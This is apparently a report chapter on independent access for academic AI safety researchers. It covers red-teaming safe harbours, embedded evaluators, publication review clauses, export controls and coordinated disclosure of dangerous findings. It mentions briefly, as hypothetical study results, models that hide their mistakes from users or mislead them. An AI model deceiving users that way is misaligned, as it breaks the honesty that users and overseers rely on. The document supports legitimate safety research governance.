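The usage policies are a bigger obstacle than the size of the awards, because safety research often requires what they forbid, such as getting a model to give dangerous advice. Anthropic will consider an exemption for researchers who already collaborate closely with one of its employees, and the employee has to start the approval process. Others can apply to its bug bounty, which pays people who find ways around its safeguards. A professor who wants to study those safeguards on their own terms therefore needs a close collaborator at the company and has an incentive to preserve that relationship.

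Other developers offered less, according to a July 2025 comparison of seven developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute found that Google DeepMind provided many mentors for young safety researchers, but it listed no credit programme. It found neither mentoring nor funding at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. However, Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu had released the weights of their frontier models, which for many projects are worth far more than $1,000. Anthropic gave the deepest access in the comparison to one person, Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research, who had the same access as an employee.

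Developers are more generous to academics who use their models as tools. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) promised 100,000 researchers at selected institutions free access. The programme could help a safety group write code or analyse data. But it provides ChatGPT seats with usage limits that depend on the award, and a controlled experiment normally needs the API.

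Academics who study cybersecurity face a further problem because developers now put extra safeguards around the cyber abilities of their most capable models, and research credits do not remove them. A team testing whether such a model could break into a hospital's network will mostly learn how well the safeguards work. Anthropic also acts against any organisation whose prompts break its rules too often, and a realistic cyber test consists almost entirely of such prompts. The team can ask for vetted access to a less restricted version, but it must show who will use the model and how it will protect the account. This is harder for a laboratory whose students change every year than for a security company. The team could instead test an open-weight model, but the results may understate what the best closed models can do.

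### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers promise not to punish good-faith research. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. As far as Longpre and colleagues knew, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts over public-interest research. The paper omits most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders cannot check how common such suspensions were. It does describe one case, in which Midjourney, an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that it reproduced other people's work.

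Fear of account suspension can also change what researchers study. Longpre and colleagues reported, based on informal discussions, that some researchers might choose milder attacks, or test text when images would reveal more, because they need their accounts for other projects. They acknowledged that these discussions left out researchers the risk had deterred altogether.

In the legal part of the proposal, the developer would promise not to sue researchers for good-faith testing. It would treat such testing as authorised under American computer-misuse law and waive any claim that the researcher had unlawfully bypassed a technical protection. It would also set aside any of its own terms that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the work was done in good faith.

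The technical part covers researchers' accounts, because researchers can lose access even if nobody sues them. The developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would not restrict research merely because it was against the company's interests. It would offer independent review of access requests and a transparent appeal process for suspensions, and would reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalised.

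In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the policy covers, avoid disrupting the service, leave other people's data alone and report vulnerabilities promptly. They would also have to keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The developer could not be the sole judge of whether they had acted in good faith.

### Could a safe harbour shelter misuse?

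Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain legal protection just by claiming to be researchers, because the protection depends on what a person does, whoever they are, and nobody gets immunity in advance. Someone who used a model to commit fraud could not later show that they had followed the rules. The argument is convincing with respect to lawsuits, and the threat of a lawsuit probably does little to stop an anonymous criminal anyway.

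The worry is more serious for accounts. When a user sends hundreds of requests for malware, the developer has to decide quickly whether to stop them, and a week-long review will be too late if the user is a criminal. The proposal limits this risk in one respect, because the model can still refuse every request from a researcher whose account the developer has promised not to penalise.

Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to tell researchers from criminals. Universities, non-profits or a public body such as NAIRR could vet researchers beforehand, give them traceable access keys and be responsible for any misuse. Alternatively, developers could suspend accounts as they do now but offer a fair appeal, ideally with outside review. A good system would need both. Vetting suits a planned university project, because the research office already knows who is involved, but it would not have helped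 the artist. The paper also acknowledges that a developer could partner with a few friendly universities and leave out the critical ones.

### What developers have adopted

OpenAI was the first to respond. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, it extended its safe harbour for security research to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for traditional security flaws, but kept the final say over who had acted in good faith, which gave little assurance to researchers whose findings embarrassed the company. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

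In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor that any company can adopt. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that companies adopting it promise not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support researchers if others do. The article names no frontier developer that had adopted it, and describes OpenAI and Anthropic as controlling their own programmes more tightly.

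HackerOne's older standard for security research handles disagreements better than leaving them to a company's sole discretion. If the two sides dispute whether someone acted in good faith, HackerOne tells them to look to common practice among security researchers. That works less well for safety research, which has hardly any common practice. Security researchers largely agree on how to demonstrate a vulnerability without stealing data, but nobody has settled how many times a student may try to make a chatbot encourage self-harm.

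Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's credit programme includes the technical part of the proposal. OpenAI tells researchers who think it has suspended them by mistake to appeal through its own help centre. Anthropic applies its standard enforcement to everyone in its programme. Anthropic's separate disclosure policy defines good faith as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. That definition does not clearly cover a study of how often a model misleads its users.

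### Where computer-misuse and copyright law leave researchers

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) by holding that people who are entitled to obtain information do not break the Act merely by using it for an improper purpose. A researcher with a valid account who sends forbidden prompts is therefore safer than before, though the developer could still sue for breach of contract. A researcher who opens a second account after a ban is in a much worse position, because the developer has plainly withdrawn permission.

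Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. The policy does not bind private companies, and a later administration can withdraw it. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For instance, a test for political bias is not obviously security research.

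The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other faults in generative AI. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, largely because the obstacles they described came from developers' terms and account controls, which the exemption would not have removed. This suggests that copyright law was a smaller obstacle to their research than those terms and controls.

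Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, as passed, makes unauthorised access a crime and contains no defence for good-faith research. A developer's promise cannot protect a researcher from the criminal law in any country. Some outputs, particularly sexual images of children, can be illegal to produce even for a test, so a group that might generate them needs legal advice before it starts.

For most academics, losing access to a model is a bigger risk than being sued, because a developer that dislikes a study can close the researcher's account without the expense of going to court.

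### Access that does not depend on goodwill

A few laws and public commitments also cover outside access. The table shows which ones a university researcher can use directly and which require somebody to appoint the researcher first.

| Arrangement | Who gets access | Can a university researcher use it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Outside evaluators whom the developer selects | Can apply, but the developer chooses |
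| EU AI Act | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Only if appointed |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted | Yes, but for platform data |
| California's frontier AI law | Nobody outside the company | No |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Auditors or evaluators that work with the companies | Only if a company chooses them |

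Developers that sign the EU code also agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the models' written reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards. They don't have to do this for models that pose no more risk than one already assessed. They must publish the criteria by which they select evaluators, so academics can see what they need to qualify.

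Signatories to the code also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for their tests or published findings, provided the evaluators follow rules much like those Longpre and colleagues proposed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused. Some leading developers have therefore accepted both the legal and technical parts of a safe harbour for these evaluators, but the code does not protect a researcher who simply opens an account.

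The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model, demand access to it, including to source code, and appoint independent experts to help. An academic could be one of those experts, but would be answering the Commission's questions.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act comes much closer to a right of access for academics. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator and must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data. The platform can ask for changes only if it does not have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, and it must propose an alternative. Only the regulator can end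 access, and it must hear the researcher first.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act would have changed Meta's election study, in which the company chose what the academics could request. But the article covers data about systemic risks on platforms and does not let anyone test a language model. It applies to an AI developer only through a service that the EU has designated as a very large platform or search engine. The Commission has enforced the Act's rules on researcher access, fining X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Under a similar rule for AI models, developers would no longer choose the researchers, but the procedure would be slower than filling in a company's form.

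American rules let companies decide whether to give outside researchers access to their models. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how they use outside assessors and protects certain employees who report dangers. It does not require developers to give outsiders access. In the White House Accord of September 2026, developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge gives university researchers no enforceable rights.

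### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. That would be more access than any research programme provides. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe a model during training and talk directly to staff.

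Anthropic began with Accenture, a consulting company. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, none of which is a university.

The OpenAI agreements give narrower access than promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail and states that the access is not "employee-like". The non-profit's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected alignment tests and records of earlier runs. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused.

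In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could see OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. Even Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the assessors were good choices and their projects valuable, but concluded that OpenAI had not kept its chief executive's promise.

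Working on an evaluation team embedded in an AI company would not suit most academics. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, which few professors could fit around teaching. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that companies and evaluators discussed barring staff embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A doctoral student who compares models from several companies could hardly accept that. The companies also wanted control over what evaluators publish, which would be even harder to accept for a student who has to submit a thesis.

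Payment is another difficulty. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic is paying Accenture, but according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, many of them academics, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering finding. They also ask developers not to treat embedded evaluators as a substitute for wider access for independent researchers. This last request matters most for universities, because a company that already hosts embedded evaluators may see no need to give outside researchers access.

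### Clauses for an access agreement

A university that needs more than an ordinary account should ask for a signed agreement. The wording below is a starting point for its lawyers.

| Clause | Wording to ask for |
|---|---|
| Version and duration | The developer will keep the named version available until the end date, with the same filters and query limits. |
| Permitted tests | The project may run the listed tests even where the usage policy forbids them, and the developer will label its accounts accordingly. |
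| Security | The university will give access only to named people, store attack prompts in encrypted form and report a suspected leak within 24 hours. |
| Confidentiality | Only documents that the developer marks as confidential are confidential. The model's replies, the results and this agreement are not. |
| Termination | The developer may end or reduce access only if the law requires it, or for a serious breach that the university has not corrected within 30 days. A research result is never a breach. |
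| Emergency suspension | The developer may suspend access at once to stop a security threat, for at most ten working days, and must give its reasons in writing. |
| Appeal | Either side may take a dispute to a named person outside both organisations, who will decide within 20 working days. Access continues in the meantime, except during an emergency suspension. |
| Compensation | If the developer ends access in breach of this agreement, it will fund the student for up to 12 more months. |

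A developer could reasonably object to some of these terms, because running an old model for one student costs money and the company may discover an unforeseen danger in a version. The university could accept a six-month notice period for retiring a version if the developer agrees to keep that version running for a final round of experiments. This request has some precedent, since Anthropic already provides API access to some retired models in special cases. The university should be less flexible about the 30 days to correct a breach, because a group that has made an honest mistake needs time to fix it.

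The appeal clause will probably be the hardest to get. Under Transluce's agreement, disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI regards this committee as independent, though it is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which owns part of the company. If a specialist evaluator like Transluce could not get an outside appeal, a single professor is unlikely to. A public funder that supports dozens of projects has a better chance, and could negotiate one agreement for all of them.

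### Losing access halfway through a doctorate

Suppose a doctoral student in Britain, on £40,000 a year for four years, plans three studies of one closed model. By month 24 the student has finished the first, which shows that the model often hides its mistakes from users. The student has collected 20,000 of the 45,000 replies needed for the second study and has not begun the third. The supervisor sends the first paper to the developer as a courtesy. A week later the developer closes the account, saying that the student had used prompts to try to make the model deceive people.

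With an ordinary account, the student can appeal only to the developer. The usage policy may well forbid such prompts, so the stated reason could be accurate even if the paper was the real reason. The student has one finished study, an incomplete dataset, and two years and £80,000 of funding left.

A list of permitted tests would matter most when a developer objects to a study. If the agreement expressly allowed prompts that invite deception, the developer could not call them a violation. It would have to give another reason for its objection or admit that it objected to the result.

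An AI company might claim that a student's account posed a security threat. The security clause helps the university respond, because the university can show who had access and where it kept the data. If the claim was baseless, the student would lose at most ten working days. If the student had shared a password with a friend, the university would have 30 days to fix the problem.

Those 30 days would give the student time to finish the second study, even if the developer eventually won the argument. At 1,500 queries a day, the student could collect the remaining 25,000 replies in 17 days. The notice would not be long enough for the third study, which the student still has to design, so the end date matters as well.

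A developer can stop a study without closing the researcher's account. It could cut the limit to 100 queries a day, so that the second study would take another 250 days. It could also tighten the filters until the model refused most of the prompts, or retire the model version. The first clause in the table makes each of these actions a breach, while an agreement that covered only termination would not.

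If the developer withdraws access during a dispute, a broad confidentiality clause might prevent the student from showing the model's replies to examiners or telling the funder why the project stopped. A narrow clause allows both, and lets the student explain the withdrawal in the thesis. Knowing that the student can do so may also make the developer more careful.

If the outside reviewer found no breach on appeal, the developer would have to keep the model available until the agreed date. It might refuse anyway, and a court would probably be reluctant to order a company to keep serving a customer it no longer wants. In that case, the compensation clause would provide a further £40,000, giving the student a year to rebuild the third study on an open-weight model. If the developer had paid the money to the university or an intermediary at the start, nobody would have to sue for it.

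Even with these clauses, the developer could still refuse to renew the agreement or to let the student study its next model. The supervisor can limit the harm from losing access by planning at least one of the three studies on an open-weight model, and by collecting data from the closed model as early as possible, before sending its developer any results.

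## Publication rights, review periods and sensitive findings

In 1987 the American drug company Flint Laboratories asked Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to compare its thyroid drug, Synthroid, with three competing products. Dong had written favourably about Synthroid the year before, and both sides expected it to outperform the others. Under the contract she signed, her data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from the company. Rennie (1997), a deputy editor of the medical journal *JAMA*, recounts in *Thyroid Storm* how that clause kept her results out of print for years.

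By the end of 1990, Dong's team had found that patients absorbed the same amount of hormone at the same speed from all four products. Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years trying to discredit the study. It objected to the choice of patients, the laboratory tests and the statistics, and alleged ethical problems that it never specified. Yet Boots had agreed to the statistical methods in advance, and its representatives had visited about three times a year to check the work. Two university investigations found only minor, easily corrected problems.

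*JAMA* accepted the paper and planned to publish it on 25 January 1995, but Dong withdrew it 12 days before that date. One university lawyer had told her the clause was unlikely to cause trouble, but a new one warned that the university would not defend the authors if Boots sued. Company employees then published their own analysis of her data, without acknowledging her team, and reached the opposite conclusion. Dong's paper appeared in April 1997, after the *Wall Street Journal* had exposed the dispute and the American drug regulator had concluded that the company was misbranding Synthroid.

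The company had a lot to lose. Synthroid dominated a market worth $600 million a year, and Dong's team estimated that patients could save $356 million a year by switching. According to the Los Angeles Times (1997), that estimate assumed that only half of prescriptions would change. In March 1995, two months after Dong withdrew the paper, the chemical company BASF bought Boots's drug business for $1.4 billion.

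The company's president said he had stopped a flawed study that would have put patients at risk. The scientific disagreement was partly real. The company's analysis adjusted for patients' pre-treatment hormone levels, which Dong's team thought inappropriate. Rennie also concedes that individual patients' results on one important measure differed, although the averages were similar. But the company could have made these points in a published reply, as it eventually did.

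The University of California already prohibited such clauses. It allowed a sponsor 30 days to comment and another 60 if someone needed to file a patent application. But nobody in the administration had reviewed Dong's contract before she signed it. Rennie thinks the university could still have asked a judge whether the clause was reasonable, and that the company would probably not have risked the publicity of a lawsuit. He may be right, but refusing the clause before signing would have been far easier. A professor who signs a developer's confidentiality agreement without telling the research office takes the same risk Dong did.

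Dong's contract was not unusual. Rennie cites a 1994 survey of American research centres run jointly by universities and companies, in which 35% of agreements let the sponsor delete information from a paper, 53% let it delay publication, and 30% allowed both. So 58% of the agreements gave the sponsor at least one of these powers.

### Notice, comment, delay and veto

Prepublication review can give a sponsor, meaning a funder or a developer, four different powers.

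| Power | What the sponsor may do | Compatible with independence? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Read the paper before it appears | Yes |
| Comment | Suggest changes, which the authors may reject | Yes |
| Delay | Hold the paper back for a time | Yes, if the agreement limits the reasons and the length |
| Veto | Refuse permission to publish, or delete results | No |

A developer also needs a way to keep its confidential information from being published. A right to remove such information is compatible with the researchers' independence if it covers only what the developer supplied. If the agreement also treats the researchers' results as confidential, the developer can use that right to block their publication.

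A sponsor can have more power to block findings than it uses. In November 2025, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max after OpenAI had reviewed and approved the text. METR said that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that METR had not changed its conclusions or tone in response. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

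METR had also removed material from its earlier report on GPT-5. Sato, who works at METR, wrote on LessWrong that it had removed details of the assurances OpenAI had given, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. These removals don't sound sinister, but outsiders can't check METR's account of them.

METR negotiated better terms for a 2026 pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft one week before publication, explicitly as notice, and made only minor edits and additions in response. The companies could still redact their own non-public information. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, the redactions had removed nothing important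 to its conclusions.

However, any company could have left the pilot without explanation before approving the use of its information. This comes close to a veto, because readers might never have learned that the company had taken part. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with developers affected how hard it resisted redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. A university in a similar study should insist on the right to name any company that withdraws.

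Readers can judge the effect of a sponsor's comments more easily if they can compare drafts. When METR (2026) revised its review of part of an Anthropic risk report, it published both versions and an appendix explaining the differences. A university group could similarly post a list of the changes it made after a sponsor's review.

### What funders and developers require now

| Body | Terms on publication | How the terms are known |
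|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Limits set case by case | Guidance to applicants |
| UK research councils | Free access to papers from the day they appear | Published policy |
| Gates Foundation | Preprints under an open licence | Published policy |
| OpenAI, for outside testers | Written approval before publication | Published contract excerpts |
| DARPA, fundamental research | No review of papers | Published policy |
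| DARPA, other research | Written approval before publication | Published clause |

Applicants to the Alignment Project asked whether they would need approval to publish. AISI replied that any restrictions would depend on the funding source and the type of project. It expected standard grant reporting rules to apply in general, but told applicants to check with the funder before releasing results. Because the programme has many funders, a university cannot tell in advance from this reply whether a particular funder will want a veto. The research office should get the funder's answer in writing before the team accepts the award.

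UK Research and Innovation has required immediate open access for research articles submitted since April 2022, normally under a licence that lets anyone reuse the text. The rule applies only once a paper exists, so it does not force a team to write up a disappointing result. The Gates Foundation's preprint rule protects researchers better against delay, because they can release a paper without waiting for a journal. A group with both kinds of funding and a developer's approval clause could have one agreement that requires it to publish and another that forbids publication.

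OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with organisations that test models before release. Testers may publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI approves it in writing. OpenAI has let several testers publish detailed reports. It says payment never depends on the findings, and that it reviews papers for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the approval clause does not limit OpenAI to those two grounds, and the excerpts set no deadline for its answer.

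The definition of confidential information in the excerpts also covers the outputs of any model, version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. A team that compares a released model with a version that lacks safety training may be able to publish its results for the released model but need special permission to publish the rest. That could still be true years later, because OpenAI is unlikely ever to release the other version. Under one excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain secret. These contracts are for testers, and a university with an ordinary account would not normally sign them, but they are a good guide to what a developer may ask for in return for deeper access.

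DARPA's terms depend on whether it classifies the work as fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. DARPA says its awards for fundamental research carry no restrictions on publication or citizenship, with rare exceptions for national security. Researchers can publish these papers without review, although DARPA reviews press releases. For other research, publication requires written approval from DARPA's Public Release Center, which asks for at least three weeks' notice. If a proposal does not qualify as fundamental research, DARPA may help the university redesign the work, or the university may have to accept restrictions.

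AI Forge requires government approval for noncitizens, so a university should not assume that a project under the programme counts as fundamental research. The requirement is hard to reconcile with DARPA's general policy, which is not to restrict unclassified subcontracted work if the main contractor and the researchers both consider it fundamental and the contracting office certifies it. Universities receive AI Forge subcontracts through Riverside Research, so they should ask Riverside for that certification before signing.

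### Export controls and foreign students

A sponsor's veto can also affect who may work on a project. Under American export controls, showing controlled technology to a foreign student in the United States counts as an export to the student's country (a "deemed export"), and the university may need a licence.

The fundamental research exclusion takes most university research out of export control rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023), it covers technology and software that researchers intend and are free to publish. The University of Texas at Austin's *Export Control University Exceptions* explains that foreign members of the university can take part in such research without a deemed export licence.

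Under guidance from the US Department of Commerce, which administers the rules, a sponsor can review a paper for two purposes without affecting the exclusion. It can check whether publication would compromise patent rights, as long as any delay is temporary, and whether the researchers have inadvertently revealed proprietary information that it gave them. But if the sponsor will also consider whether to withhold the results, the research no longer qualifies, according to the University of California. A university can therefore lose the exclusion by signing an agreement that allows such a review, even if the sponsor later approves every paper.

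Other universities warn of less obvious ways to lose the fundamental research exclusion from export controls. Florida International University's *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research* says that a review disqualifies a project if it lasts longer than the sponsor reasonably needs to filter out proprietary data, as does an open-ended requirement to wait "pending review". The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions* lists private confidentiality deals between a professor and a sponsor as another way to lose the exclusion, even if the research contract does not mention them.

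OpenAI's approval clause would probably forfeit the exclusion. The company could argue that an unreleased model's outputs are its proprietary information, but the clause requires approval for every publication, including those that contain no such outputs.

Foreign students may still be able to work on a project that loses the exclusion, but the university has to work out whether the regulations control the technology and, if so, whether it needs a licence for each student's country. Much ordinary research code will not need one, but the assessment takes time, and a cautious research office may keep foreign students off the project in the meantime. If four of a laboratory's six doctoral students are on visas, the professor may have to start with only the other two.

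Results qualify for the exclusion again once every restriction on them has expired or the sponsor has removed it. This does little to help a student who has already spent a year on another topic. The exclusion never covers controlled technology that a developer provides for the study, so the university has to check that technology separately.

### Reporting a dangerous finding

Most safety findings need no special handling. A paper showing that a model flatters its users would not help anyone commit a crime, and warning the developer in advance would mainly help it manage publicity. Coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell a developer about a flaw privately before publishing, suits findings that would help someone cause harm before the developer could act.

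AI researchers have no settled practice for this. Longpre and colleagues found that views differed widely on whether and when to notify companies, and that companies varied in how likely they were to respond. Without clear guidance, some researchers shared sensitive findings only with close contacts, so others could not build on the work. Computer security has an established procedure, which a university could adapt as follows:

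1. The team confirms the problem, records the model version and stops once it has enough evidence.
2. Someone at the university outside the team judges how serious the problem is and whether other developers' models may share it.
3. The team tells every affected developer privately on the same day and names a publication date, commonly 90 days later.
4. Each developer acknowledges the report within five working days. If one does not, the team contacts a public body such as AISI.
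5. The developers work on a fix, and the team tests it.
6. The team publishes on the named date, whether or not the developers have finished, and leaves out anything that is still dangerous.

The fixed date gives developers a reason to act quickly. If a fix is nearly ready and the possible harm is severe, the university can agree to wait longer, but it should set a new date when it does. Waiting does little good once people have downloaded an open-weight model, so the main decision is what to leave out of the paper permanently.

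### Who decides what to withhold

Developers and researchers may disagree about whether a detail is dangerous. A developer may call a finding hazardous because it is embarrassing, while a researcher may underestimate the hazard because a striking example makes a better paper. Giving the developer the final word would let it veto publication. Leaving the decision to the researchers preserves their independence, but few of them are experts in biological weapons or attacks on power grids.

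The university and the developer would do better to name an outside expert in the relevant danger before the project starts. The expert would decide only whether specific details should stay out of the paper, within ten working days. If the expert missed that deadline, the team would publish its conclusion without the disputed details. The developer would then gain little by prolonging the argument, and the researchers could not publish something dangerous just because the expert was slow.

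Safety institutes already recommend separating conclusions from details. UK AISI describes a Canadian proposal for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold material such as cyberattack datasets. Withholding such material protects both the test and the public. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that readers also need to know which risks a test addresses and in what context its results apply.

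A paper can report which model version the team tested, how often its safeguards failed and whether the developer has fixed the problem, without explaining how to repeat the failure. This gives regulators and customers most of what they need, but other scientists cannot check the result, and the developer can deny it more easily. The team can reduce both problems by having two outside researchers reproduce the finding under a confidentiality agreement, and by stating in the paper what kind of material it left out and why.

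In the United States, if researchers decide to restrict part of their results, that part can become subject to federal export controls even though the rest of the paper remains exempt. A group that keeps dangerous material on a shared drive should ask its research office whether foreign students may still open the files.

### A model publication clause

The following wording keeps the University of California's 30-day and 60-day periods but closes some gaps. "Sponsor" covers both the funder and the developer, and if they are different organisations, their reviews run at the same time.

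1. The university will send the sponsor each proposed publication at least 30 days before making it public.
2. Within those 30 days, the sponsor may identify in writing any confidential information that it supplied, or any patentable invention. The model's replies, the research results and this agreement are not confidential.
3. The university will remove the confidential information that the sponsor has identified, and may tell readers that it has done so.
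4. If someone needs to file a patent application, the sponsor may have one extension of up to 60 days.
5. The sponsor may comment on the rest of the paper, but the authors decide what to change. The sponsor may not alter or delete any result or conclusion.
6. If the sponsor does not respond within 30 days, or once any extension has ended, the university may publish without further permission.
7. A revised paper needs another review only if it contains new confidential information from the sponsor, and that review lasts at most five working days.
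8. During a review, the authors may submit the work to a journal, a conference or thesis examiners who will keep it confidential.
9. Nothing in this agreement prevents researchers from warning a regulator or people in immediate danger.

The clause allows an extension only for patents because American universities could lose the fundamental research exclusion if they gave sponsors a wider right to delay publication. Patents rarely suit AI safety methods, so most papers should wait no more than 30 days. Dangerous findings go through the disclosure procedure instead, and the university sets the date.

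The third item could still cause trouble if a result makes no sense without the developer's confidential information. For instance, a team might find that a fault gets worse in larger models, but the developer keeps the models' sizes secret. Before the study starts, the team should agree with the developer on how it may describe the sizes, perhaps as "small", "medium" and "large".

The last item responds to cases like that of Nancy Olivieri, a medical researcher whom Rennie also discusses. During a drug trial in the 1990s, she became concerned that the treatment was losing its effect and might endanger patients. The manufacturer, with which she had signed a confidentiality agreement, tried to stop her from presenting her findings. She presented them anyway and then feared a lawsuit. A researcher who finds that a chatbot is encouraging patients to stop taking their medicine should not have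 to wait 30 days to tell a regulator.

### A conference deadline and a thesis

Suppose a conference has a submission deadline of 20 May. To be sure that the review and any extension end by then, the group would have to send its draft to the sponsor by 19 February, and few groups have their results three months early. If the group sends the draft on 20 April and the sponsor asks for the full extension on the last day, the review ends on 19 July. A group that could not submit until the review ended would miss the deadline and might wait months for another suitable conference.

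Under the eighth item, the group can submit on 20 May while the review continues, provided the conference keeps submissions confidential. Some conferences post submissions online immediately, so the group should check the policy first. The sponsor's review period ends well before the conference announces its decisions in September. The group can also ask the university to file a provisional patent application, which in the United States is much quicker to prepare than a full one and may make the extension unnecessary.

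Reviewers at these conferences often ask for another experiment and give the authors a week or two to respond. The authors could not answer in time if every revision started another 30-day review, which the seventh item prevents.

A thesis is less flexible, because the student's funding usually ends on a fixed date. Suppose a student plans to submit on 30 September and sends the thesis to the sponsor on 31 August. With an extension, the review could last until 29 November. If the student had to wait until then to submit, someone would have to fund another 60 days of pay, about £6,600 at £40,000 a year. Under the model clause, the student submits on time and the examiners read the thesis in confidence. Only the public copy in the university library is delayed until the review ends. The student can avoid that delay too by sending each chapter to the sponsor as a separate paper during the doctorate,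 since chapters already reviewed don't need a second review.

OpenAI's published terms would not give the student that certainty, because the excerpts require approval before any "publication or disclosure", and disclosure could include showing the thesis to examiners.

### Signs that a publication agreement is failing

Repeated extensions are the easiest sign to spot. Boots raised one objection after another, and Dong changed the manuscript several times to satisfy the company. A research office should log when it sent each paper to a sponsor, when the sponsor replied and what it objected to. If a sponsor asks for a second extension, or raises a new objection to a passage it has already reviewed, the office should refuse and cite the agreement.

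Unpublished negative results are harder to notice because nobody has to forbid their publication. Rennie describes a survey of about 2,100 life scientists, almost 20% of whom had delayed publishing results by more than six months. Of those, 28% (about 5% of everyone surveyed) said they had done so to slow the spread of undesired results. The survey did not establish whether the scientists or their sponsors had wanted the delay.

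In AI safety, a negative result might be that a promising safeguard did not work, or that a feared behaviour did not appear. A developer might prefer to withhold the first kind of result, and a foundation worried about AI might be less eager to publicise the second. Funders can discourage this selective reporting by publishing a list of the studies they support, with each study's main question, and requiring at least a short public report within a year of the project's end. Anyone could then see which studies had not published a report.

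The third sign is a confidentiality term that covers the agreement itself. OpenAI's excerpts include one, so a tester may be unable to tell readers that the company could have blocked the paper. Dong's case shows that such secrecy can also keep colleagues from helping. The American Thyroid Association, which received more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from Synthroid's manufacturer, debated whether to ask the company to allow publication. Francis Greenspan, the paper's senior author, stayed away from the debate, partly because the contract prohibited him from discussing the study, and the motion narrowly failed.

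## Keeping developers out of the four decisions

Contract clauses protect one study at a time, and only if the sponsor agrees to them. An institution that stands between sponsors and researchers can apply the same rules to every study it funds. The best-known example is in air pollution research, where vehicle makers have helped pay for studies of their own products' exhaust since 1980.

### The Health Effects Institute

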